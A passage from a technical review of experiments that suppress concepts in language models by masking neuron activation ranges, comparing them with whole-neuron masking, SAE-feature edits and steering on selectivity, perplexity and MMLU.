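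The share of the auxiliary loss that range masking avoids gives a fairer comparison between models. For GPT-2, it is 57% on Emotions, 59% on AG News and 90% on DBPedia-14. For Llama, it is 15% on Emotions and 27% on both AG News and DBPedia-14. The share tends to be higher where concepts overlap less. In both models, DBPedia-14 has the largest proportion of comparisons with little overlap, and Emotions has the smallest. We would expect this pattern if ranges work by separating concepts, but six results are too few to establish a relationship.

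Masking whole neurons doesn't lower BERT's auxiliary accuracy, so range edits have no loss to prevent. The accuracy rises slightly, probably because masking makes the target label less likely, and some texts that BERT used to mislabel as the target then get their correct label.

BERT also mostly keeps the concept the edit is meant to remove. On DBPedia-14, it still labels about 98% of target texts correctly, although the average probability it gives the correct label falls from 0.99 to about 0.22. A label with that probability can still rank first when the rest is split among 13 others. Range masking does lower BERT's probabilities on the auxiliary classes less than whole-neuron masking does. On Emotions, the average probability of the correct auxiliary label falls by 7 points under range masking and by 27 under whole-neuron masking.

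### Variation between classes

Range edits fail to remove some concepts, which the averages don't show. On DBPedia-14, GPT-2's accuracy on the targeted class falls by 78 points on average. For one class it falls by only 13.5 points, and GPT-2 still labels that class correctly 85% of the time after the edit.

The Emotions averages leave out extreme results. With those included, GPT-2's auxiliary loss is 12.0 points under whole-neuron masking and 7.6 under range masking, so the difference between them falls from 5.9 points to 4.4.

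For some target classes, range masking harms the other (auxiliary) classes more than whole-neuron masking does. When the fourth AG News class is the target, GPT-2's accuracy on the auxiliary classes falls by 8 points under range masking and 2 under whole-neuron masking, and the probability it assigns to the correct auxiliary label falls by 51 points and 4 points, respectively. Averaged over all four AG News classes, range masking lowers this probability more than whole-neuron masking does (22 points against 16), although it lowers accuracy less.

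Range masking zeroes only some of the values that whole-neuron masking zeroes, which usually does less harm. But it can do more harm when neurons cancel each other out. Suppose that on a business article neuron A adds 3 to the evidence for "business" and neuron B subtracts 3. Whole-neuron masking zeroes both, which leaves the evidence unchanged. If only A's value lies in the target's range, range masking zeroes A but leaves B, and the evidence for the right answer falls by 3.

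### Positive and negative reviews

IMDB and SST2 have only two classes, so the only auxiliary concept is the opposite of the target. Across the three models, range masking never saves more than 2 points of auxiliary accuracy on either dataset.

In BERT and GPT-2, there is again no harm to other classes for range edits to avoid. When GPT-2's accuracy on one class of IMDB reviews falls by 90 points, its accuracy on the other rises by 5. An edit that only biased the model towards one of its two labels would produce this result. The model would misclassify most reviews in the target class and correctly classify a few more in the other, without losing any knowledge of what makes a review positive.

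Range masking fails more clearly on Llama. Whole-neuron masking lowers accuracy on the auxiliary class by 27 to 52 points, and range masking avoids only 2% to 6% of that loss. When one SST2 class is the target, range masking lowers accuracy by 28 points on the target and 31 on the other class. Haider and colleagues suggest that models store coarse two-way concepts more redundantly. That could explain why some targets lose little accuracy, as in BERT, but not why Llama's auxiliary classes lose so much. A simpler explanation for Llama is that positive and negative reviews have very similar activations on most of the selected neurons, so the range for one contains most of the other's activations.

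Llama's probabilities also suggest that the edit disrupts more than the choice between the two labels. With one IMDB class as the target, range masking reduces the average probability of the correct label to 0.17 on target reviews and 0.22 on the others. If Llama could no longer distinguish the reviews but still put all its probability on the two labels, the two averages would add up to 1. They add up to about 0.4, so most of the probability has probably moved to words that aren't labels.

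### How much depends on the new value

All the results so far come from setting activations to zero. Haider and colleagues also tried the milder edits on Llama with DBPedia-14, using 30% of neurons again. The average losses over all 14 classes, in percentage points, are:

| New value | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Auxiliary, whole neuron | Auxiliary, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 98 | 98 | 90 | 66 |
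| Mean on Wikipedia text | 94 | 94 | 63 | 41 |
| Constant dampening | 71 | 70 | 32 | 23 |
| Adaptive dampening | not applicable | 69 | not applicable | 19 |

Editing within ranges reduces the damage to auxiliary classes for every kind of edit that can also be applied to whole neurons. The replacement value matters about as much as the range. Compared with zeroing within ranges, replacing whole neurons with their means does slightly less damage to the auxiliary classes (a 63-point drop) and removes nearly as much from the target. Combining ranges with a replacement value other than zero works best.

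Constant and adaptive dampening remove almost the same amount from the target, so we can compare their effects on the auxiliary classes directly. Adaptive dampening preserves 4 points more on those classes than constant dampening. It preserves 47 points more than zeroing within ranges, but mostly because dampening is a weaker edit. With either kind of dampening, Llama can still name the target class on about three texts in ten.

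### Results by layer

Haider and colleagues repeated the zeroing test in all 12 layers of GPT-2, with the Emotions dataset and 20% of neurons. Averaged over the six emotions, the losses in percentage points are:

| Layer | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Auxiliary, whole neuron | Auxiliary, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 68 | 15 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 72 | 51 | 84 | 56 |
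| 4 | 65 | 41 | 71 | 50 |
| 5 | 63 | 50 | 59 | 57 |
| 6 | 69 | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| 7 | 66 | 36 | 75 | 43 |
| 8 | 55 | 32 | 45 | 25 |
| 9 | 51 | 57 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 43 | 53 | 14 | 23 |
| 11 | 51 | 52 | 25 | 23 |
| 12 | 57 | 57 | 6 | 5 |

Neither edit isolates an emotion in layers 3 to 7. The auxiliary emotions lose about as much as the target, and sometimes more. This is consistent with the late separation in the AG News plots.

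In layer 10, range masking harms the auxiliary emotions more, with a loss of 23 points compared with 14. It does more harm for four of the six targets, and for one of them the auxiliary loss rises from 8 points to 40. Range masking also removes more of the target in this layer, so it is a stronger edit overall but not a more precise one. For one emotion, range masking raises target accuracy in every layer from 7 to 11.

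Layer 12 gives the cleanest result, and Haider and colleagues recommend it for targeted edits. But masking ranges in 20% of its neurons is only slightly cleaner than masking those neurons entirely. Performance on the auxiliary emotions drops 4.5 points with range masking and 6.0 with whole-neuron masking, and one target emotion accounts for most of the drop in both cases.

GPT-2's main results probably come from layer 12. Haider and colleagues call the layer they edited "penultimate", which would normally mean layer 11, but they may have counted the output layer as the last one. In the main results, the two edits' target losses are within half a point of each other for every emotion. They are about as close in layer 12, but differ by about 6 points for three emotions in layer 11.

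The target columns for the earlier layers are puzzling. Editing 20% of neurons covers about 154, and the ranges should miss only about two of these on a typical target text. Yet in layer 2, whole-neuron masking removes 68 points from the target and range masking removes 15. One explanation is that the edits also affected tokens before the answer. Whole-neuron masking would then zero the neurons at every token, while range masking would zero them only where a token's value fell in a range computed for the final token. Attention in the following layers would carry this difference to the answer. No attention follows layer 12, which would explain why the target losses match there. Haider and colleagues say they edited "the appropriate token", which doesn't make clear whether earlier tokens were also edited. If this explanation is right, the smaller auxiliary losses in early layers come partly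 from a weaker edit.

### Changing the share of neurons

The advantage of ranges grows as an edit covers more neurons. GPT-2's accuracy collapses when whole-neuron masking goes beyond half the layer, but declines only gradually with range masking. Haider and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: a larger selection includes more neurons that other concepts use, and zeroing so many neurons moves the model far from its normal state.

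Some of this difference is unavoidable. If an edit zeroes every neuron in the last layer, every text gets the same vector of zeros and GPT-2 gives the same answer each time. Range masking at 100% leaves the values outside the ranges unchanged, so the vectors can still differ between texts. The gradual decline means that enough of these values remain on auxiliary texts to keep many answers right. We can't tell from this whether they remain because the concepts have separate ranges or just because the edit zeroes fewer values.

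A control that zeroes the same number of neurons at random could distinguish these explanations. For each auxiliary text, we would count the selected neurons that range masking zeroes, then zero that many chosen at random from the selection. If range masking did less harm than random zeroing, the position of the ranges would matter and not only the amount of zeroing. Haider and colleagues don't report such a control, which is as necessary for the main results as for the sweep.

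### Pronouns, punctuation, brackets and verbs

The tests on single words give better results for Llama than the news and emotion labels do. Haider and colleagues used passages that stop just before the word or mark in question, such as a sentence that should continue with "she". They checked whether Llama still predicted the right continuation after an edit to the top 20% of neurons, ranked by difference of means. The average changes, with accuracy in percentage points, are:

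| Concepts | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Auxiliary, whole neuron | Auxiliary, range | Perplexity, whole neuron | Perplexity, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (6 tests) | −73 | −73 | −24 | −6 | +2.03 | +0.56 |
| Final punctuation (3 tests) | −72 | −66 | −46 | −14 | +1.49 | +0.34 |
| Opening brackets (3 tests) | −70 | −68 | −24 | −8 | +1.69 | +0.41 |
| Verb forms (4 tests) | −66 | −70 | −27 | −2 | +1.33 | +0.34 |

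Range masking avoids 65% to 93% of the auxiliary loss here, compared with at most 27% for the same model on topics and emotions. It also raises perplexity less, by 0.21 to 0.91 across the 16 separate tests, compared with 1.04 to 2.80 without ranges.

When range masking targets "she" alone, the other pronouns lose 15 points, but when it targets "she" and "her" together, they lose only 3. This is probably because "her" counts as an auxiliary concept in the first test, so any effect on the word most closely related to the target counts against the edit. Similarly, the loss falls from 7 points for "he" alone to 0 for "he" and "his" together. Whole-neuron masking shows no such benefit for either pair.

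Some tokens are harder to remove than others. Range masking lowers Llama's accuracy by 97 points on "she", but by only 38 on "they" and "them" together, 42 on the exclamation mark and 45 on "has". The results include only changes in accuracy, so a 38-point loss could be nearly all of Llama's original accuracy or less than half of it.

With 100 test passages per concept, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Small differences between the edits, such as the four extra points of accuracy range masking removes from verb forms, could easily be noise. The 16 to 32 points of auxiliary accuracy that range masking preserves are too large and too consistent to be noise.

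Several things could explain why single words do better than topics. The edits cover fewer neurons, and difference of means favours neurons on which the concepts have different averages, as range edits require. Each single-word concept is also the next word itself, and vectors near the output have to differ when the next word does. To test which reason matters most, one could rank neurons by difference of means for AG News and repeat the range edit with 20% of neurons.

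### What counts as removing a concept

The same issue affects the main experiments, because their concepts are labels that the model is about to output. Haider and colleagues gave GPT-2 a new token for each class label and trained it for three epochs to predict only that token. After this training, the last-layer vector at the answer position is used only to choose a label. GPT-2's good results on DBPedia-14 therefore come from conditions that suit the method unusually well.

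An edit at this position may remove the label but leave the model's knowledge of the subject. Questions that depend on the concept without using its label, such as one about the offside rule, would show how much of that knowledge remains. Training a new classifier on the edited vectors would be another test. If it could still identify sports articles, the edit would have hidden the information from GPT-2's output layer without removing it.

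For Llama, Haider and colleagues kept only texts that the model had labelled correctly, so its accuracy before editing is 100% on AG News and DBPedia-14, and any change of answer counts as a loss. Unlike BERT and GPT-2, Llama therefore can't gain accuracy on these datasets by correcting earlier mistakes on auxiliary texts. On Emotions, Llama's starting accuracy in the main results is about 82%, so the filter apparently didn't apply to that test.

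Many of Llama's correct answers were also uncertain. On DBPedia-14, it gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.56, compared with 0.99 for GPT-2, so a smaller disturbance could change the answer. Haider and colleagues attribute Llama's large losses to the lack of training on each dataset. That seems right, but the lack of training may both increase the overlap between concepts within each neuron and make answers easier to change even when the concepts don't overlap. Training Llama on one of the datasets and repeating both edits would show how much of the gap with GPT-2 disappears.

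### Replications and other models

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues have since tried range edits on Gemma-2-2B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, but the two papers share an author. No one seems to have published erasure results for range masking on larger models, so it's unknown whether their neurons separate concepts better or worse.

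The nearest outside evidence is a forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, about one neuron whose effect depends on its activation level. Raising the neuron's value by 0.25 to 2 made a model favour "Austin" slightly more over the generic word "the". The change was only about 0.1 to 0.15 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), which raises the odds of "Austin" over "the" by 10% to 16%. Setting the neuron to zero, or pushing it far in either direction, sharply reduced this preference. This supports the idea that a neuron can have a particular effect only within a limited range of values. It doesn't test whether different concepts occupy different ranges of the same neuron, or whether editing one range spares the concepts in another.

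## What happens to general language ability

To check for damage beyond the concepts in each dataset, Haider and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on MMLU.

Llama's perplexity is 7.0 before any edit. Zeroing whole neurons raises it to between 11.6 and 12.8, depending on the target class, while zeroing them only within activation ranges raises it to about 8. This means the average (geometric mean) probability that Llama assigns to the correct next token falls from 14% to about 8% when whole neurons are zeroed, and to about 12.5% when only ranges are.

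The table shows the changes from the other edits, averaged over all target classes. Each edit was applied to 30% of neurons. The MMLU columns are in percentage points.

| New value | Dataset | Perplexity, whole neuron | Perplexity, range | MMLU, whole neuron | MMLU, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dampening | DBPedia-14 | +3.2 | +0.66 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Mean on Wikipedia text | DBPedia-14 | +7.9 | +0.51 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
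| Mean on Wikipedia text | Emotions | +7.1 | +0.50 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Mean on Wikipedia text | AG News | +22.4 | +0.43 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Adaptive dampening | DBPedia-14 | not applicable | +0.50 | not applicable | +0.3 |

Editing ranges consistently raises perplexity much less than editing whole neurons. The worst of the 52 range edits adds 0.81 to perplexity, while the mildest of the 38 whole-neuron edits adds 2.89.

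Whole-neuron mean replacement on AG News gives the worst result, raising perplexity from 7 to about 29. Haider and colleagues call the smaller rises on DBPedia-14 "catastrophic", but they don't discuss the AG News figures or explain why they are so much higher.

Adaptive dampening raises perplexity by about three quarters as much as constant dampening for each of the 14 DBPedia classes. This is further evidence that the constant factor was 0.125, not 0.5. Adaptive dampening keeps at most half of an activation in the range, so if the constant factor had been 0.5, adaptive dampening would have been the stronger edit but done less harm for all 14 classes, which is hard to believe.

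### Fewer changes on ordinary text

Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 neurons per layer, so editing 30% of them as whole neurons changes about 920 activations at every token. Haider and colleagues don't report how many activations a range edit changes on Wikipedia text, but if it changes far fewer, that could explain much of the difference in perplexity.

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token. On DBPedia-14, constant dampening raises this loss by 0.38 when applied to whole neurons and by 0.09, or 24% as much, when applied only within ranges. If harm were proportional to the number of activations changed, dampening a random 24% of the same activations would also raise the loss by 0.09. Harm may not be proportional, but the perplexity figures alone don't establish that the ranges match any concept.

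Activations on ordinary text may also fall outside the ranges for reasons unrelated to the text's subject. The ranges for topics and emotions come from the point where Llama is about to write a label. In the middle of a Wikipedia sentence about football, Llama is not about to write a label, so its activations could miss the "sports" range.

The Emotions results with mean replacement suggest that something like this happens. Using ranges cuts the rise in perplexity by 93%, from 7.1 to 0.5, but reduces the accuracy lost on the other emotions by only 7%, from 67 points to 62. The ranges cover most of what matters for the other emotions at the answer position, but editing within them has little effect on Wikipedia text. Good separation between emotions can't explain the small rise in perplexity, because the accuracy figures show hardly any.

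The AG News test with narrower ranges ($\tau = 1$) covered every neuron in one of Llama's middle layers, yet perplexity rose by only 0.57 to 0.70. If ordinary tokens had the same activations as the target texts, this edit would zero about two thirds of the hidden vector at every token, and we'd expect perplexity to rise much more. Either ordinary activations fall outside the ranges more often, or many of the activations inside them were already close to zero, so zeroing them changed little.

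The first token of a text may also contribute to the damage from whole-neuron edits. If Llama's outlying coordinates are most extreme at that token, as they are in GPT2-Medium, a whole-neuron edit replaces those values every time, while an edit limited to a range computed at the answer position nearly always leaves them unchanged. Leaving the first token out of both edits would show how much of the whole-neuron damage comes from it.

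### A control with the same amount of editing

The random control suggested earlier for auxiliary texts also works on running text, if we apply it token by token:

1. Run the range edit and count how many of the selected neurons it changes at each token.
2. At each token, choose the same number of neurons at random from the selection and give them the same treatment, whatever their values.
3. Compute the perplexity, and repeat with several random choices.

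Suppose range masking gives a perplexity of 8.0 on ordinary text. If random edits to the same number of activations give 10, the position of the ranges protects performance on that text. If they also give 8.0, range masking helps only because it changes fewer activations than masking whole neurons.

A second set of random edits should match both the number of neurons in the range edit and the distance it moves the hidden vector, because some activations are much larger than others. Suppose a range edit zeroes 220 activations, each with a size of about 0.5. This moves the hidden vector by $\sqrt{220 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.4$. Zeroing 220 random activations moves it by at least 20 if one of them has a size of 20. The random edit would then probably do more harm even if the ranges had nothing to do with concepts.

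Even this leaves the problem of the answer position. One could address it by shuffling the class labels before computing the ranges, while keeping each range as wide as the original. The shuffled ranges would still reflect the prompt and the token position but would no longer describe any class. If they raised perplexity as little as the real ranges do, the small increase would not be evidence that "sports" occupies one part of a neuron's scale in Llama and other subjects occupy other parts.

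I think the shuffled-label control is the most useful of these tests because it addresses the explanation that the Emotions results suggest. It also needs no new data. Haider and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random edits.

### How much the MMLU scores can show

Haider and colleagues report that constant dampening within ranges frequently gives "improved or minimally altered" MMLU scores, with gains of up to 3.5 points. Suppressing a concept is unlikely to make a model better at exams, and the size of the test could explain the gains more simply.

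Haider and colleagues don't say how many MMLU questions they used, but it was probably about 200. All 90 MMLU changes behind the table are exact multiples of 0.005, or half a percentage point, which is the effect of one question on a 200-question test. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so changes on it would come in much finer steps.

For a model that gets about half of 200 questions right, the standard error of one score is

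$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

That equals the largest gain for any range edit in the table. However, this is the error for a single score, and a before-and-after comparison on the same questions is more precise, because most answers don't change. If $b$ of the $n$ answers go from wrong to right and $c$ go from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is approximately

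$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

A gain of 3.5 points means 7 more answers improved than got worse ($b - c = 7$). If 12 answers improved and 5 got worse, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the gain would be well within what chance can produce. In the most favourable case, 7 answers improved and none got worse. Chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about once in 64 tries. But this is the largest gain among 52 range edits, so one such result wouldn't be surprising.

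The averages don't support the claim either. MMLU accuracy rises by an average of 0.4 points over all 52 range edits and falls by 0.7 over the 38 whole-neuron edits. The gap of about one point is equivalent to two questions out of 200. Every edit was probably tested on the same questions, in which case averaging over more edits doesn't remove the effect of which questions happened to be sampled. On Emotions the order reverses, with whole-neuron edits gaining slightly and range edits losing slightly.

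The paper's largest MMLU gain, 5 points, comes from a different edit, which adds a fixed vector to Llama's hidden vector. That edit also raised perplexity by 1.25. A model that got worse at predicting text probably didn't get better at law and chemistry, so this gain is another reason to treat changes of a few points as noise.

The test could also miss a real loss, because its standard error is about two points. A range edit that lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by three points could easily show no change. The scores rule out a collapse under range masking, but not a small harm or a small benefit.

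### What the two measures miss

MMLU would be a limited test of language ability even with all 14,000 questions. It is usually scored by comparing the model's probabilities for four answer letters, so an edit can spoil the model's predictions for thousands of other tokens without affecting the result. For example, whole-neuron mean replacement on AG News quadruples perplexity but changes MMLU accuracy by only a tenth of a point on average. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the much milder range edits preserve language ability.

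MMLU accuracy does fall when the damage is extreme. When Haider and colleagues removed a single direction from the hidden vector in one layer, accuracy fell by about 21 points and perplexity rose by more than 900. But 200 multiple-choice questions can miss a lot of less severe harm.

Perplexity is more sensitive, but it averages over every token. A rise from 7.0 to 7.5 adds 0.069 to the average loss. The probability of every correct token could have fallen by about 7%, which few readers would notice. Or 99% of tokens could be unaffected while the other 1% became about a thousand times less likely. If that 1% were names, numbers or the word "not", the model would be much less useful.

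The average also mixes intended and unintended effects. Wikipedia contains articles about sport, and a successful edit against sport should make the model worse at predicting them. Reporting perplexity separately for articles about the target concept and for all other articles would distinguish the two effects.

Under both measures, the model also never builds on its own mistakes. To compute perplexity, researchers feed the model the real text and have it predict one token at a time, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. When the model writes freely, it continues from its own output. If an edit caused a serious mistake at one token in 200, and mistakes were independent, a 500-token answer would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. With a range edit, each new token also changes the activations that determine which neurons the edit affects next.

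The experiments also don't test instruction following. They use the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-3B, which continues text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Most people use models that have. An edit could leave such a model's general knowledge intact but make it exceed a word limit, use the wrong format or answer in the wrong language.

Most importantly, neither measure shows whether the model still writes about the suppressed concept. The low perplexity of range edits adds to this worry, because activations may rarely fall within the edited ranges in ordinary text. If so, the edit leaves the model's writing intact because it changes almost nothing there, and it won't suppress the concept there either. The single-word tests, in which Llama continues natural sentences, reduce this worry somewhat for words like "she", but there are no similar tests for topics and emotions.

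*Fairness Pruning*, a paper on editing neurons that respond to demographic attributes in small Llama-3.2 and Salamandra models, uses a broader mix of tests that combines standard benchmarks with qualitative evaluation. A similar approach would suit range edits, because a person reading a few dozen continuations could quickly notice repetition or missing subjects that an average score can hide.

### Measurements for a convincing claim

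To show that a range edit removes a concept and preserves the rest of a model's abilities, a study would need at least these results:

- The share of activations that the edit changes on ordinary text, with the first token counted separately.
- Perplexity under random edits matched for number and size, and under ranges from shuffled labels.
- Perplexity on text about the target concept and on other text, including the tokens with the largest losses.
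- MMLU accuracy on the full test, with the number of answers that change in each direction.
- Long continuations and instruction-following tasks, scored by judges who don't know which model wrote which answer.
- How often the edited model writes about the target concept when a prompt invites it to, compared with the original model.

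## Range edits compared with sparse features and steering

Besides editing whole neurons or ranges, someone who wants to suppress a concept could edit the features of a sparse autoencoder, or shift the whole hidden vector along a single direction, which changes many neurons together. Most of the evidence comparing range edits with these last two methods comes from two papers that share three authors.

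### Five edits on neurons and SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues compared whole-neuron masking, range masking, adaptive dampening, AURA and APP on the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, and then on SAE features of the same models. To edit features, they computed them from the hidden vector with the SAE's encoder, changed some of them, and converted the result back into a hidden vector with the decoder. They made all edits in the last layer, at the token where the model gives its label.

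They measure selectivity as the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the auxiliary concepts. An edit that lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on the target and by an average of 10 on the others therefore scores 0.30.

On unmodified Gemma, range masking is no more selective than whole-neuron masking. With DBPedia, their selectivity scores are 0.168 and 0.169. Both edits lower accuracy by about 36 percentage points on the target class and 19 on the others, but range masking raises perplexity by 0.7 and whole-neuron masking raises it by 10.9. The table shows averages over the five datasets, with accuracy in percentage points, for Gemma's neurons and for an SAE with about 65,000 features, roughly 93 of which are active at once.

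| Edit | Target, neurons | Auxiliary, neurons | Perplexity, neurons | Target, features | Auxiliary, features | Perplexity, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | −34.9 | −23.7 | +18.3 | −54.6 | −27.0 | +3.8 |
| Range masking | −34.3 | −22.9 | +1.3 | −54.5 | −23.8 | +0.5 |
| Adaptive dampening | −24.5 | −15.3 | +0.7 | −54.2 | −22.4 | +0.3 |
| AURA | −10.9 | −5.3 | +2.0 | −51.0 | −7.0 | +0.4 |
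| APP | −18.3 | −2.0 | +0.3 | −48.5 | −7.6 | +0.2 |

We would expect the near-tie on neurons from Gemma's low separability scores, because the two edits zero almost the same values at the answer position. As with Llama, the large difference in perplexity must come from something other than separation between concepts.

APP raises perplexity the least in all 25 comparisons on Gemma and in 8 of the 10 on DeepSeek. On neurons, this is partly because APP removes about half as much of the target as range masking does, and a weaker edit usually disturbs the model less. The comparison would be fairer if APP were strengthened until it removed as much of the target as range masking.

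The advantage of APP and AURA is much clearer on SAE features. They remove nearly as much of the target as masking does, but lower the scores of the other concepts by 7 or 8 points instead of 24. Across both models, APP is more selective than range masking in 24 of the 25 comparisons on features, and AURA in 22. The published tables show AURA as the most selective of the five edits in 13 of the 20 comparisons on Gemma's features, although the text gives 14. On Gemma's neurons it is never the most selective, and on Emotions it harms the other classes more than the target.

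Fereidouni and colleagues say that APP and AURA succeed because they use the other concepts' activations, which range masking does not use. This explanation is convincing because adaptive dampening does not use them either, and it does little better than range masking on features.

Using features doesn't always help range masking, either. When the target is a part of speech, range masking on this SAE's features removes 68 points from the target and 62 from the others, for a selectivity of 0.05, compared with 0.15 on plain neurons. The other three Gemma SAEs do no better than 0.06.

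### The cost of features on DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows a trade-off between selectivity and perplexity that Gemma doesn't. Moving from neurons to features raises the average selectivity of range masking from 0.11 to 0.39, but the perplexity increase also grows, from about 1 to 8. For APP, selectivity rises from 0.14 to 0.42, and the perplexity increase grows from 0.1 to 3.5.

Part of this increase in perplexity may come from the SAE itself. An SAE never reproduces the hidden vector exactly, so the model gets slightly worse even if nobody edits a feature. If the published figures include this error, it adds roughly the same amount to the increase for every edit on the same SAE. The smallest increase for any edit on DeepSeek's features is 1.3, so reconstruction error probably adds no more than 1.3. The edits themselves must cause most of the increase in cases such as range masking for parts of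 speech, where perplexity rises by 15.4.

The selectivity scores also depend on the model's accuracy before the edit, because an edit can't remove more correct answers than there are. With the DeepSeek SAE, all five edits remove exactly 9.8 points from the target emotion, probably because the model named the right emotion only about 10% of the time before the edit, which is worse than guessing among six. Its low selectivity on Emotions, about 0.09 for every edit, is therefore very little evidence about the edits themselves. Gemma has a similar but higher ceiling on DBPedia, where all five edits on the 65,000-feature SAE remove about 41 points.

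Each figure comes from a single run. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated some of the experiments, including those on AG News, and got identical results. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not how much the results would change with different training texts.

### How much better features separate concepts

SAE features separate concepts better than neurons on every dataset. The entropy-based separability score ranges from 0.39 to 0.72 for SAE features and from 0.29 to 0.44 for neurons. For the two SAEs in the main Gemma comparison, the range is 0.43 to 0.71. When two SAEs are the same size, the one with fewer active features separates concepts better. On AG News, for example, the sparser of the two 16,000-feature SAEs scores 0.65 and the other scores 0.57.

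However, the score has a rule that favours SAEs. A feature scores 1 if all of its activations come from one concept, no matter how rarely it is active. Suppose a feature is active on one sports article in a thousand and never on business articles. Its value is nearly always zero, so it rarely helps us tell the two kinds of article apart. If we counted the zeros as activations, the score would be about 0.02.

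This rule could explain much of the improvement. The sparser 16,000-feature SAE scores 0.650 on AG News, and Gemma's neurons score 0.366. If 45% of the SAE's features responded to only one class and the rest were no better than neurons, the average would be 0.65. The erasure experiments exclude features that are active on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts, so the rarest features can raise the separability score without contributing to the edits.

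A simpler count of overlap also favours SAEs, though. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active neurons or features for each concept. For parts of speech, about 38% of the listed neurons appear on every list, compared with about 18% of the listed features in a 16,000-feature SAE.

Even the SAE features that separate concepts well don't separate every text. The business story about Microsoft and Dell and the world story about a hurricane have nearly equal activations on Gemma's neuron 1621. They are just as close on one of the best SAE features, with activations of 61.7 and 62.2.

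### Does separability predict selective edits?

Fereidouni and colleagues plotted selectivity against separability for every combination of model, SAE and dataset. The correlation was 0.77 for the average of the four partial edits (APP, AURA, range masking and adaptive dampening) and 0.66 for full masking. They conclude that partial edits can exploit separation between concepts in a way that full masking can't.

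The plot has 35 points, 10 for neurons and 25 for SAE features. The neurons have low separability and low selectivity, and the features mostly have higher values of both. Pooling these two groups produces a strong correlation between separability and selectivity, even if separability predicts little within either group. Any other difference between neurons and features, such as how many units are zero on a given text, would contribute to that correlation.

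Using only the 25 points for SAE features, I calculate a correlation between separability and selectivity of 0.56 for partial edits and 0.67 for full masking. Separability still predicts selectivity, but the correlation is now higher for full masking, so the data don't support the claim that partial edits benefit more from separation.

Comparing SAEs on one dataset at a time also removes the differences between datasets. On DBPedia, the four Gemma SAEs rank in the same order on separability and on the average selectivity of partial edits. But on parts of speech, the SAE with the lowest separability (0.43) gives the most selective edits. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is also overstated, because each of the five datasets appears seven times, so the points aren't independent.

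### Ranges on SAE features

Haider and colleagues suggest that SAEs and ranges are complementary, with an SAE separating most concepts and ranges dividing those that are still mixed. They tested this on Gemma with DBPedia. Limiting the edit to ranges reduced the accuracy loss on other classes from 17 to 14 points for one SAE and from 17.5 to 10 for another, while the loss on the target class hardly changed. The increase in perplexity fell from 9.5 to 1.0 for the first SAE and from 6.2 to 0.3 for the second.

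These figures match those of Fereidouni and colleagues almost exactly, so they appear to come from the same experiment and don't count as a replication. They do add detail on the size of the edits, which changed 81 of the 16,000 features in one SAE and 59 of the 65,000 in the other. Only about 226 and 153 features, respectively, are active on a typical text, so if the edited features were all active on a target text, the edit would change more than a third of the active features.

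### Steering with a difference of means

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden vector. To suppress a class, Haider and colleagues took its mean hidden vector $m_t$ and the mean $m_o$ for the other classes, and changed each hidden vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + a\,r, \qquad r = m_t - m_o.$$

They tried several values of $a$ and found that −2 removed the target most precisely. With $a = -1$, the average target text would move to the average of the other classes. With $a = -2$, it moves to $2m_o - m_t$, which is as far from that average as where it started, but on the opposite side. Texts from the other classes move by the same amount, although the edit should leave them unchanged.

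They steered Llama-3.2-3B at layer 14 and compared the results with their narrow-range test ($\tau = 1$ on every neuron). The classes below follow the standard order of AG News, and accuracy is again in percentage points:

| Target | Target, steering | Target, range | Auxiliary, steering | Auxiliary, range | Perplexity, steering | Perplexity, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −3 | −95 | −16 | −19 | +1.25 | +0.59 |
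| Sports | −98 | −98 | −1 | −34 | +0.96 | +0.70 |
| Business | −100 | −91 | −35 | −29 | +0.88 | +0.57 |
| Science/technology | −98 | −89 | −3 | −39 | +1.36 | +0.68 |

For sports and for science and technology, steering removes at least as much of the target as range masking does, while the other classes lose 1 to 3 points instead of 34 to 39. Haider and colleagues therefore undersell steering when they describe the two methods as comparable apart from steering's failure on one class and its higher perplexity. The steering test appears from the figures to have used 60 texts per class and the range test 80, so the two may not have used the same texts, but the choice of texts can't explain such a large difference in the other classes' losses.

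Steering may spare the other classes because it moves them away from the targeted class. A business article moved further from sports still looks like business, or at least no more like any other class. Zeroing neurons, by contrast, could make the article look more like another class.

The "world" class has a steering direction, but the method used for the table above missed it. That method averaged activations over all the tokens of a text, and steering with the resulting vector barely affected "world". Haider and colleagues infer from this that the concept has no clear steering direction. In their next experiment, however, they computed the vector from the last token, and steering reduced accuracy on "world" by 94 points and on the other classes by only 2.5.

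However, the last-token vectors raised perplexity on ordinary text much more, by 2.2 to 5.7. Averaged over the four classes, they removed 98 points from the target class and 24 from the others.

### Steering only inside ranges

Haider and colleagues then combined range edits with steering by adding the steering vector's value to a neuron only if the neuron's activation was in the target's range. Across the four classes, this gave almost the same average accuracy losses as ordinary steering, 97 points on the target and 26 on the other classes. Perplexity rose by 1.3 on average, compared with 4.1 without ranges.

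The average combines opposite effects for different target classes. Ranges reduced the loss on the other classes from 27 points to 14 when the target was sports, but increased it from 44 to 56 when the target was science and technology.

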